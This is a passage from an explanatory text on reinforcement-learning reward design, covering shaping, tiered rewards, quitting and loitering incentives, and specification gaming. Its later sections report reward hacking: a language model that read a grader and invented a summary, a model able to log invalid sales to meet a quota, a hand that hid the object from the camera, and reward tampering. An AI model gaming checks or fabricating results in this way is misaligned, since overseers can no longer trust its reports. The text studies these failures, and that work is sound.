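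### Shaping also depends on the starting table

Potential-based shaping can still mislead a learner early on. On the simplified track, with minus the distance as the potential, a cart at 7 gains 0.3 points for staying put and 1.2 for moving right. If the cart's table starts with all zeros and it happens to stay first, the entry for staying rises above the others and the cart keeps standing still.

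Müller and Kudenko extended the threshold to this case. For potential Φ, the entry for a move from s to s′ rises on its first update if

r∞ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

A good combination of potential and starting values satisfies this condition for moves to a higher potential and for no others. At position 7, a starting value of 5 works because (1 − γ)Q₀ is then 0.5. But at −10, staying put adds 2 points. Any starting value high enough to discourage staying there would also discourage moving right from 7, so no single value suits the whole track.

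Müller and Kudenko showed that potentials that rise smoothly always have this defect somewhere, and used exponentially growing potentials instead. If the potential doubles with each step towards the target, a step forward adds 0.8 times the current potential, staying put subtracts 0.1 times it, and a step back subtracts 0.55 times it. The signs are right at every distance, as long as the starting values match the ordinary reward.

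Where they don't match, adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can compensate. This is useful for neural networks, whose starting values are hard to set. The constant shifts each shaped reward by b, which should equal (1 − γ)Q₀ − r∞.

The paper's grid experiments show how much this matters. In one, the potential was the correct value of each state, which is about the best hint a designer could give. The learner still failed to find the best route within 100,000 steps when its table started at −1 or 1, but succeeded quickly from 0. The best start was slightly pessimistic. The paper prints it as 0.01, although by its argument the value should be just below zero. A second experiment based the potential on the distance to the goal and tried tables starting at −1, 0 and 1. With a plain goal reward, only the matching b led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. With a penalty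 of 1 point per step, again only the matching b worked, but some runs still failed because the shift also made running out of time attractive.

The rule carried over roughly to DQN. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock its way out of a valley and loses 1 point per step, the rule gives a b of about 1. The learner solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and a shift of 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the learner earns 1 point for every step that a pole stays up, any shift of 0 or below helped and any shift above 0 ruined performance. Exact matching isn't possible with a network, because training on some states also changes its estimates for states it has never visited.

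### Tiers with a guarantee

Some of the researchers behind *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* returned to the threshold from another direction. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, asked which tier values guarantee sensible behaviour in tasks with goals to reach and obstacles to avoid, when the designer knows nothing about how actions work. With three tiers, where reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the task, the condition is

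r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the same threshold as before, the return from wandering among ordinary states forever. Reaching the goal one step later changes the return by γᵗ(1 − γ)[r_background/(1 − γ) − r_goal], where t is the number of steps the learner would otherwise have taken. The condition makes this change negative, so every delay lowers the return. By the same argument, delaying a collision with an obstacle raises the return.

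Zhou and colleagues proved that the best policy under such a reward is Pareto-optimal. This means that no other policy can be more likely to have reached the goal, or to have avoided obstacles, by some point in time without being less likely to have done one of these at some point. The guarantee doesn't determine how the policy trades a faster route against a safer one, but it rules out plainly bad policies, which are easy to produce by accident. For a small grid with a lava pit, they drew 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal. Under 90.5 percent of these rewards, the best policy was not Pareto-optimal.

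With more than three tiers, the condition becomes

r₁ < Hr₂ < H²r₃ < … < Hᵏ⁻¹rₖ ≤ 0

where H = 1/(1 − γ) and tier k is the goal. At γ = 0.9, each tier's penalty must be more than ten times the next one's. Six tiers could have rewards of −1,111.1, −111.1, −11.1, −1.1, −0.1 and 0. Mukherjee's values of 0, 1 and 5 do not meet the condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Values of −1.1, −0.1 and 0 would meet it, and would also make a table of zeros optimistic.

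Zhou and colleagues chose negative rewards partly for that reason, and their learning curves show how much the starting values matter. In one task, the learner had to collect four flags in order on a grid and then reach a goal, and its reward tier depended on how many flags it had. They compared the tiered reward with a plain penalty of 1 point per step, and with the same penalty plus shaping that used the tiers as its potential. When every entry in the table started at zero, Q-learning was fastest with the tiered reward, and it was orders of magnitude slower with the shaped reward than with the plain penalty. Because the potentials were negative, shaping gave a large positive reward for each move within a tier, which made zero a pessimistic starting value. When every entry started at 100,000, the learner explored systematically under all three rewards and was still fastest with the tiers,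 so their advantage was not only due to the starting values.

On four grids, with 300 runs for each setting, Q-learning usually reached the goal for the first time sooner when the reward had more tiers. But the tiers were based on distance to the goal, combined in two of the grids with distance from the start, so adding tiers also gave the learner more information about where to go. The experiment therefore supports giving the learner that information, but it does not show that jumps are better than slopes.

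Learning was also fastest with tiered rewards on three tasks with image inputs and a neural network, although the shaped reward did better at first in one of them, a task with four rooms. Five tiers worked best in that task, and adding more slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues had compressed all rewards into the range from −1 to 0, so the rewards for the tiers nearest the goal were only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵ below zero and practically indistinguishable.

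### Learning from missed goals

Optimistic starting values cannot help if there are too many states to visit. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. The learner flips one bit at a time and loses 1 point per step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so even a learner that never tried the same pattern twice would practically never find the right one. A penalty equal to the squared distance from the target solves this puzzle, but the researchers wanted a method that didn't need such guidance.

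Their method, hindsight experience replay, lets the learner learn from failed attempts. After an episode, the learner stores its experience as usual and then stores it again with a different goal, such as the state it reached. The episode was a success for that goal, so some stored rewards now differ from the rest. Because the network receives the goal as an input, what it learns about one goal can help it with others. DQN alone solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits, and DQN with hindsight replay solved it for 50.

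They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target. The reward was 0 if the object was within a set distance of the target and −1 otherwise. A standard actor-critic learner solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states helped somewhat, but only with sliding. Hindsight replay led to almost perfect performance on all three tasks.

When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced this pass-or-fail reward with several based on distance, the learner failed on every task, with or without hindsight replay. Even the best of these rewards, minus the squared distance, failed. Rescaling or clipping the distances didn't help. They suggest two reasons. The distance reward differs from the measure of success, which was whether the object ended up close enough. It also penalises clumsy pushes, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

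Later work found a less extreme contrast. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on similar arm tasks and on a simulated hand that turns objects, with five runs each. With hindsight replay, the pass-or-fail reward was still best, but the learner could now learn from distance rewards too. Without hindsight replay, distance rewards were usually easier to learn from. The advantage of pass-or-fail rewards in these tasks therefore depends on hindsight replay, which removes their main drawback.

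Plappert and colleagues also think that a network can estimate values more easily when it only has to separate success from failure, and that a distance reward pushes the learner towards the most direct strategy. A less direct strategy may work better, such as a hand gripping an object properly before turning it.

Hindsight replay also needs the learner to reach some useful outcomes by chance. In the 2017 lifting task, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out these starts, and the learner always failed with hindsight replay alone but did much better when it also had demonstrations. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that these starts were unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air.

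### Shaped and unshaped costs on a real cart

An experiment on a physical machine comes closest to separating the difficulty of finding a reward from the other effects of the reward's shape. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained a neural-network version of Q-learning on a cart with a hanging pole. The cart had to swing the pole up and balance it while staying near the middle of its track. The learner chose one of three speeds 20 times per second. Commands took about a tenth of a second to have an effect, so the network received the last six states and actions as input.

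Lange and colleagues use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In both versions, hitting the end of the track costs 1 and ends the episode, entering a zone just before the end costs 0.05, and an ordinary step costs 0.01. The versions differ only in the middle of the track. The shaped cost there is

0.01 × (1 − cos a)/2

where a is the pole's angle from upright. It falls smoothly from 0.01 for a hanging pole to 0 for an upright one, so every higher swing reduces the cost. The unshaped cost is 0 if (1 − cos a)/2 is at most 0.3 and 0.01 otherwise. By that formula, the cost drops to zero once the pole is within about 66 degrees of upright and is flat on either side of the jump.

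They ran five training runs with each version. They also repeated the unshaped version twice, adding a single recorded episode in which a trained policy swung the pole up. The averages in the table cover only successful runs, and the last column gives the pole's mean angle from upright while balancing.

| Training | Successful runs | Episode with the best policy | Steps to swing up and stay up | Remaining error |
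|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped cost | 5 of 5 | 93.2 | 66.2 | 1.56° |
| Unshaped cost | 4 of 5 | 161.5 | 68 | 2.20° |
| Unshaped cost, one demonstration | 2 of 2 | 89.5 | 63.5 | 1.53° |

With the shaped cost, all five runs progressed similarly. The pole first swung over the top within 40 episodes, and in most runs it then spun repeatedly for a while before the learner caught it. The best policies appeared between episodes 74 and 108. With the unshaped cost, four runs first found the low-cost region at around episodes 45, 70, 145 and 210, and the fifth did not find it in 300 episodes. Once a run had found the region, its costs fell about as quickly as they did with shaping.

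The threshold is consistent with these long searches. With an ordinary cost of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.98, it is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and an untrained network of this design gives values scattered around 0.5. The learner therefore probably began close to the threshold, with nothing in its estimates to drive a systematic search.

The demonstration runs are the most informative because they kept the unshaped cost and changed only whether the learner had seen the goal. Seeing one successful episode made learning about as fast as in the shaped runs. This suggests that the jump was not much harder to learn from than the slope, and that most of the delay came from searching for the goal. There were only two demonstration runs, but both found their best policies earlier than three of the four successful runs without a demonstration. The unshaped cost's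 flat region around the upright position may explain its larger balancing error, but two of those four runs and both demonstration runs balanced about as well as the shaped runs.

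## Penalties that favour quitting and bonuses that favour loitering

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in a run that never ends, but most practical runs end when the learner succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The sign of the reward then matters, because a learner that loses points at every step can gain by ending the run early, while one that earns points can gain by prolonging it.

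This happens in Q-learning because there is no next action after a final step, so the update uses the reward alone and counts the future as zero. Zero is higher than the value of continuing when the future rewards are penalties, and lower when they are bonuses.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that isolate this effect. In both, the learner can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the run. The best policy is to keep moving if every step earns 1 point, and to leave at once if every step loses 1 point.

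### Driving off the track

Suppose the simplified track has no barriers, so that a cart moving past −10 or 20 falls off. It pays the quadratic penalty for the position where it lands, which is 441 points at −11, and the run ends. From −8, falling off takes three steps and costs

361 + 0.9 × 400 + 0.81 × 441 = 1,078.2

Driving to the target takes 18 steps and incurs a total penalty of 289 + 0.9 × 256 + 0.81 × 225 + … = 1,254.8. The best policy from −8 is therefore to drive off the edge.

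| Position | Cost of driving to the target | Cost of leaving by the nearer edge | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1,669.0 | 441.0 | leave |
| −8 | 1,254.8 | 1,078.2 | leave |
| −7 | 1,073.1 | 1,294.4 | drive to the target |
| 19 | 173.9 | 208.9 | drive to the target |
| 20 | 237.5 | 121.0 | leave |

The boundary stays between −8 and −7 without discounting, so discounting is not the cause. From −8, the agent loses 1,202 points by leaving and 1,785 by driving to the target. From −7, it loses 1,526 by leaving and 1,496 by driving.

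*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes the same problem in simulated bodies that must keep their balance. Researchers often end an episode when the body falls over, which usually speeds up learning. But if the rewards are negative, this creates a false optimum in which the learner falls as soon as it can. An "alive bonus", a fixed number of points for every step before the fall, removes this false optimum.

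### How large the final charge must be

A designer can also prevent quitting by making the penalty for it larger than anything the learner could lose by staying. The cart loses at most 400 points per step on the track, so by staying it loses at most 400/(1 − 0.9) = 4,000. If the penalty for falling off is more than 4,000, the cart always does better to stay on.

A penalty for leaving of just over 1,669 points would be enough to stop the best policy from quitting, because that policy loses 1,669 points in reaching the target from −10. But early in training, the learner may not have learned how to reach the target. If its only alternative is to stand still at −10, which loses 4,000 points, it scores better by leaving and taking the smaller penalty. A penalty above 4,000 makes leaving worse than standing still.

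An alive bonus of 400 points per step has almost the same effect. A cart that falls off loses all later bonuses, which are worth 0.9 × 4,000 = 3,600 points at the moment of the fall. Adding the 441 points it would lose even without the bonus brings the total loss to 4,041.

Lange and colleagues used the rule for their physical cart and pole. An endless series of ordinary steps adds up to a penalty of 0.5, half the penalty for hitting the end of the track. Their learner typically hit the end half a dozen to a dozen times in a training run, mostly in the first few episodes.

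Their calculation leaves out the zone just before the end of the track, where the penalty is 0.05 per step and staying forever would bring a total penalty of 2.5. If the cart receives the ordinary penalty after leaving the zone, crashing brings a smaller total penalty than leaving only when getting out takes at least 15 steps, or three quarters of a second.

The rule requires a largest possible penalty per step, which a quadratic penalty on an endless track doesn't have. Suppose the cart can switch itself off at any time for a penalty of 4,000 points. From 27 positions away, driving to the target incurs a penalty of 3,679.5, so the cart drives. From 28 away, the penalty is 4,040.6, so the cart switches itself off. A higher switch-off penalty only moves this boundary further out. Capping the quadratic penalty at 25 points per step fixes this, because any switch-off penalty above 250 then makes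 driving the better choice at every distance.

### Waiting beside the target

With bonuses, the learner may avoid finishing the task. Suppose reaching position 10 completes the task and ends the run, and both bonus rewards give their usual 5 points for it. A cart at position 9 can finish now or stay there forever.

| Reward | Return from finishing | Return from waiting at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | 0 | −10 |
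| Bounded linear bonus | 5 | 40 |
| Tiered reward | 5 | 10 |

Only the quadratic penalty makes the cart finish. Under the tiered reward, the cart waits at position 9 because it earns one point for being close. Mukherjee's text implies that the outer tier excludes position 9. If it did, waiting there would earn nothing and the cart would finish.

The finishing reward must exceed the value of waiting, which is 40 under the linear bonus and 10 under the tiers. A reward of 50, the value of staying at the target forever, is enough for both. The required reward grows with the discount factor. At 0.99, waiting at 9 is worth 400 under the linear bonus and 100 under the tiers.

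In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a program to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward function learned from human feedback. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned function gave points for states that usually come shortly before success. The program climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. It could collect points there indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

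A small penalty per step can discourage such waiting. *CaPtain* (2026) describes training robot agents that must issue a finish command when their task is done. After the share of missed finishes rose to about 20 percent per round, the designers added a penalty of 0.008 for every physical action after success and 0.005 for every further request, up to a total of 0.45.

Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) give a general proof in *SCoCaT* and apply it to spacecraft docking. If hovering just outside the goal earns R points per step and entering the goal ends the run without a reward, hovering forever is worth R/(1 − γ). A spacecraft that enters after k steps collects only the first k of these rewards, so entering later always earns more.

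In their experiments, the spacecraft kept earning rewards after reaching the goal, but each time it broke a safety limit, the training method scaled down all later rewards, as if the run had ended with a certain probability. Just outside the goal, the spacecraft earned 99 percent as much per step as it did inside. By Arora and colleagues' formula, hovering there is worth more than staying inside the goal if staying inside has even about a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of ending the run and hovering has none.

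With this method, a simulated floating platform spent at least a tenth of its time at the goal in only 0.4 percent of episodes. Without safety limits, it did so in 49.8 percent, although it tended to pass through the goal too fast. Arora and colleagues then added a second value estimate, which counted the steps spent at the goal and ignored episode endings caused by violations. This raised that share to 100 percent, while compliance with the safety limits fell only from 99.4 to 98.8 percent. On a physical platform, the new method succeeded in three of four runs and the old one in none, but these are too few runs to be conclusive.

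### The robot that waited

A learner that cannot end the run may still avoid penalties by doing very little. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot trained to greet people in places such as a cafeteria. It could wait, look towards someone, wave or offer a handshake. A prediction network estimated whether a handshake, eye contact and a smile would follow. The robot's Q-network received 1 point when all three predictions were right, nothing when only some were, and a penalty when all three were wrong.

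Qureshi and colleagues tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Three volunteers judged whether the robot's choices in recorded scenes matched what a person would do, and a penalty of 0.1 gave the best results. With high penalties, the robot waited and rarely looked towards anyone. Waving or offering a hand changes what people do next, which makes their reactions harder to predict.

The size of the penalty can change which action is best. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a wave all three predictions are right 60 percent of the time and all three are wrong 20 percent of the time, while after waiting the figures are 50 percent and 2 percent. With a penalty of 0.1, waving earns 0.58 points on average and waiting earns 0.498. With a penalty of 1, waving earns 0.40 and waiting earns 0.48.

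A lack of exploration probably does not explain the waiting. The Q-network learned from a fixed record of 13,938 interactions that the robot had already gathered over 14 days, so a high penalty could not keep the results of waving out of the training data.

### Crashing and parking in driving rewards

A self-driving car can avoid every collision by staying parked, so its reward function has to make driving worthwhile without making crashes acceptable. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked published reward functions by comparing a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking place. Hardly anyone would prefer the crash, but it earned more points under seven of the nine reward functions whose totals they could estimate. One of the seven, however, was for a racing game.

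The table gives undiscounted totals for five of the nine, based on Knox and colleagues' assumptions about speed and distance.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City streets, reward for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City streets, reward for matching a set speed | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
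| Crowd of pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but this value omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their later calculations match the figure in the table.

In the roundabout task, the car earns about 5 points every tenth of a second, so it makes up for the 10-point collision penalty in about 0.2 seconds. A crash lowers the total by 623.5 points compared with arriving, but 612.5 of those are points the car can no longer collect because the run has ended. This gives the learner a strong reason to avoid crashing when it could otherwise arrive, but no such reason when the alternative is staying parked, because a parked car doesn't collect those points either.

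The last two reward functions in the table rank parking above crashing, but they still favour driving over parking even when collisions are frequent. At the intersection, driving scores higher than parking if at least 83.5 percent of trips succeed, which corresponds to one collision every 0.11 km. In the crowd, the limit is one collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that even this stricter limit allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers have.

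A heavier penalty could teach the car never to move, much as the robot learned to wait. Under the intersection reward, a beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −4.65 points by driving and −1 by staying parked. Knox and colleagues say designers could avoid this by starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car improves, since a penalty light enough for a beginner will be too light for a good driver.

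More recent reward functions differ in whether a collision ends the run. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal, subtracts 0.75 for a collision and lets the run continue. A car that crashes and never arrives scores less than a parked car, but one that crashes once and still arrives scores 0.25 points more than the parked car. *SceneFactory* (2026) subtracts 6 points for a collision and ends the run, and it gives progress along the route a weight of 2. If this means 2 points per metre, 3 metres of progress offset a collision, leaving aside the reward's other terms.

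Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give simulated drivers different collision penalties and end the run after a collision only for drivers with a high penalty. At the highest setting, a driver loses 2 points for a collision at 10 metres per second and earns 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints. Apart from smaller terms, a driver on an eight-waypoint route gets −1 point for crashing halfway, 0 for staying parked and 2 for arriving. This ranks the three outcomes correctly, but driving is still worth more on average than parking if more than a third of trips succeed and the rest end in a halfway crash.

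Even so, their better model collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow, the system they were trying to reproduce. A lenient reward can still produce a safe driver, because a car that can arrive safely gets more reward for doing so. Leniency is more dangerous when the car cannot drive safely and should stay parked.

### Endings that are not real

Some runs end only because a programmer or supervisor stops them. If the learner treats such a stop as a real ending, it values the future at zero even though the task could have continued. Sisask and colleagues stop each run after 20 to 40 seconds, but they add the estimated value of the last state so that the time limit does not count as a loss.

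*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) tested what happens without this correction when an expert can stop a learner in the middle of a run. Although the learner received no reward or penalty for being stopped, it put avoiding interventions ahead of everything else, and its success rate collapsed. The paper solves this by ending the run but still counting the value of the next state.

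*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) studies a one-tenth-scale racing car that earns points for speed. After a crash, a separate controller steers it away from the wall and the car drives on. The usual update treats the crash as the end of the run and so removes the value of all later driving, which the paper calls a hidden collision penalty. On one simulated course, recovery took 38 steps on average. At a discount factor of 0.99, that delay should remove only about 32 percent of the later value.

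On that course, Honda and colleagues replaced the usual update with one that counts the recovery time and also subtracts the average reward. The share of test drives that ended in a collision fell from 70 to 3 percent, and the average return rose from 52.9 to 139.7. Crashes became rarer even though the learner now lost less by crashing. The researchers think that the network could not reproduce the very steep drop in value just before a crash under the usual update, and learned the new, shallower drop more accurately. Both changes were needed, since 50 percent of test drives ended in a collision when the learner counted the recovery time but did not subtract the average reward. When they treated recovery as instantaneous, so that a crash brought only the explicit penalty, every test drive ended in a collision.

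## How learners exploit a badly chosen reward

By quitting early or loitering, a learner can earn a high return without doing what the designer wanted. Such behaviour is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. It can happen when the training reward is a proxy, or stand-in, for a goal that is hard to measure or write down, and the proxy does not match the goal. This mismatch is called misspecification.

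Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare the behaviour to a student copying homework to get the right answers without learning anything. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which is meant to find whatever earns the most reward. Researchers who only want to compare algorithms on a video game may even welcome the discovery of an unexpected loophole as a sign that the algorithm works.

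### Telling gaming from poor learning

Scoring the same behaviour by both the proxy reward and the designer's goal can distinguish reward gaming from poor training. A learner that games its reward scores high on the proxy but low on the goal, while a badly trained one scores low on both. Mukherjee's learner with the linear bonus scored low on both, so it had learned poorly. A cleaning robot that hides dirt under a rug and receives the maximum reward from a dirt sensor is gaming its reward.

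The test needs some standard for "low". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for the true reward, meaning the goal written as a reward. It should also require the proxy to be a sensible one to begin with, because bad results from a reward unrelated to the goal would surprise nobody. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a definition of this kind, which it credits to Laidlaw and colleagues, as a formula:

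J(best policy for the proxy) < J(reference policy)

J is the average return under the true reward. The reference policy is one that already exists, and the proxy reward must correlate with the true reward when the learner follows that policy. Training on the proxy then counts as hacking if it produces a policy with a lower J than the reference policy.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a much stricter standard. They ask whether an improvement on the proxy could ever make things worse under the true reward. Two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

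J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable or unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

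The quadratic penalty and the tiered reward are a hackable pair on the simplified track. Suppose one cart drives to 8 and stays there, while another drives through the target to 13 and stays there. Counted from the step after both reach 8, their returns under the quadratic penalty are −40 and about −64, so the first cart does better. The second does better under the tiered reward, because it earns 1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 1 = 6.31 as it passes through the tiers, while the first earns nothing. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true reward is a bell-shaped curve and the proxy is a step function that looks like a harmless simplification of it.

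Their main theorem concerns the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. On this set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically, as they do after scaling or potential-based shaping, or if one of them gives every policy the same return and is therefore useless for training.

The reason is easiest to see if a learner can toss a weighted coin at the start of a run to choose which of two policies to follow. Two unhackable rewards always share a best policy and a worst one. Suppose some other policy is as good as a 30 percent chance of the best policy and a 70 percent chance of the worst under the first reward, but as good as a 50 percent chance of each under the second. A 40 percent chance of the best policy and a 60 percent chance of the worst is then better than this policy under the first reward and worse under the second, so the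 pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have matching percentages for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues use a different proof for policies that depend only on the current state, because such policies cannot base later actions on an earlier coin toss. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state.

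The theorem still holds if we consider only the policies whose return is within some fixed amount of the best, however small that amount is, or only those that are almost deterministic.

This result does not hold for finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a task with finitely many states and actions. For any reward on such a set, there is a second, non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently but only by creating or breaking ties, so it never reverses the order of two policies. A safe proxy therefore exists, but the designer may not have picked it. The two carts on the track both follow deterministic policies, for example, yet the pair of rewards is still hackable. For infinite sets that are too thin for the main theorem to apply, the question is still partly open. Skalse and colleagues give one such set on which a harmless simplification exists and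 another on which none does, but they give no general rule.

They also say that their definition may be too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* makes the same point. The quadratic penalty and the tiered reward are a hackable pair, but they have the same best policy on the track, so a learner that finds this policy does no harm. The definition also treats a reward that fails to favor good behavior the same as one that favors bad behavior. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if solving climate change would earn the robot no points, but nobody needs to worry about the robot missing that opportunity. The theorem therefore shows that designers can hardly ever rule out gaming from the rewards alone. The likelihood of gaming depends on which policies the learner comes across in training.

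### Progress bonuses collected in a loop

In Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres because it was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away. Adding an equal penalty for each metre away would have changed the shape of the reward function so that a full lap earned nothing.

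Krakovna and colleagues describe the same loophole in Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. The boat was supposed to finish the race quickly, but it also earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It went in circles and hit the same blocks again and again.

Smoothing the jumps in the boat's bonus would not have helped, because the bicycle's bonus depended on its direction of travel and had the same problem. Making the boat's bonus smaller would have helped only if the reward for finishing then exceeded the value of circling forever. A bonus of any size gives no incentive to circle if the boat must give it back when it returns to an earlier part of the course. Ng, Harada and Russell traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals. The designer could also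 let each block count only once, but the state would then have to include which blocks the boat has already hit.

### A brick turned upside down

In the best-known case of a wrong measurement, a simulated robot arm was supposed to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, built a tiered reward. At each step the arm could earn 0.125 points for having its fingers near the first brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for having the bricks stacked. They assumed that the brick could be 3 cm up only if the arm was holding it. But at one stage of the design they calculated the brick's height from the wrong point on it, and the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it.

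In a comment under the 2020 article, Krakovna explained that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The reward was a fixed amount whenever that face was above 3 cm, so a flipped brick earned as much as a lifted one. The article had suggested that the reward grew with the face's height.

A reward proportional to height would have encouraged the arm to lift the red brick further, but flipping the brick would still have earned some unintended reward. A higher threshold might have ruled out flipping on the table, but the arm could still have placed the brick upside down on the blue one. Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point would have made flipping worthless under either reward shape. Krakovna and colleagues add that, to specify the finished stack, the designer must also require the red brick to be the right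 way up and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue one.

By the two-score test, the flipped brick is not a pure case of gaming. Under the published reward, an arm that only flips the brick earns at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 points in a 150-step episode. Popov and colleagues report that arms with average returns above 100 stacked the bricks reliably. Flipping was therefore a good way to earn the second-tier reward, but it earned much less in total than stacking, which a learner that explored better could have found.

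In another failed design, the arm held the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The reward fell from 0.25 to 0 during this gap and then rose to 1. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the run never ends, crossing the gap is worth more than holding the brick as long as it takes 13 steps or fewer, but a learner that has never stacked a brick has experienced only the loss. The designers were measuring the right things, and a reward that did not drop between tiers would have solved the problem. In the version that worked from the normal starting position, the reward rose smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm moved the brick towards the other one.

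### Thresholds met with little effort or false records

A threshold reward gives a learner no incentive to do more than the threshold requires. When the measurement is sound, as with the cart's distance from its target, a reward that keeps increasing past the threshold provides that incentive. But if the measurement is poor, the learner can meet the threshold without doing the intended task.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested this with language models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one test, the model had to complete several written tasks and save the answers in a file, but one of the task files was empty. The model had information that a program would check only whether every task had an answer in roughly the right format. In one recorded run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking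 program and then made up a summary. Replacing the pass mark with points for each well-formed answer would not have removed the incentive to invent one, since the invented summary would still earn points. To remove it, the check would have to compare the summary with the article.

In a second test, the model had to log sales on the last day of the quarter, and the valid sales were not enough to reach its quota. It could reach the quota by logging a colleague's sale or a sale with too large a discount. If the reward had been proportional to the total instead, no single sale would have determined whether the model succeeded, which might have made it less likely to log an invalid one. But every invalid sale would still have raised the score, because the tool added up whatever the model entered.

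A learner can also interfere with what an observer sees. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned from human judgements of whether it had grasped an object. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This trick would still have worked if the evaluators had given marks out of ten instead of a yes or no, but a second camera might have exposed it. Changing the reward's shape also cannot prevent what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering, in which an agent changes the reward itself or the preferences behind it, for example by taking over the computer that stores the reward.

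### A robot that hides the dirt

In a small experiment from October 2026, the gap between a measurement and a goal is easy to count. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot on a 5-by-5 grid, with dirt in four cells and a disposal bin in another. The robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. It can carry one unit of dirt at a time and must take it to the bin before picking up more.

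The proxy reward is the number of cells that are either empty or covered, which is what a cheap sensor would report. It starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is 1 point for each unit of dirt delivered to the bin, so its maximum is 4. Covering a unit of dirt takes one action and raises the proxy by 1. Picking it up also raises the proxy by 1, but delivering it does not change the proxy.

The learner was a DQN with two hidden layers of 128 units and a discount factor of 0.95. It trained for 500 episodes of 40 steps on a single layout. Its reward was the change in the sensor count, plus potential-based shaping that guided it to the nearest dirt and, when it was carrying some, to the bin. Osei compared its final policy with two hand-written policies, whose results were averaged over 20 random layouts, and with a second learner trained to avoid the loopholes.

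| Policy | Proxy score (maximum 24) | Units delivered (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|
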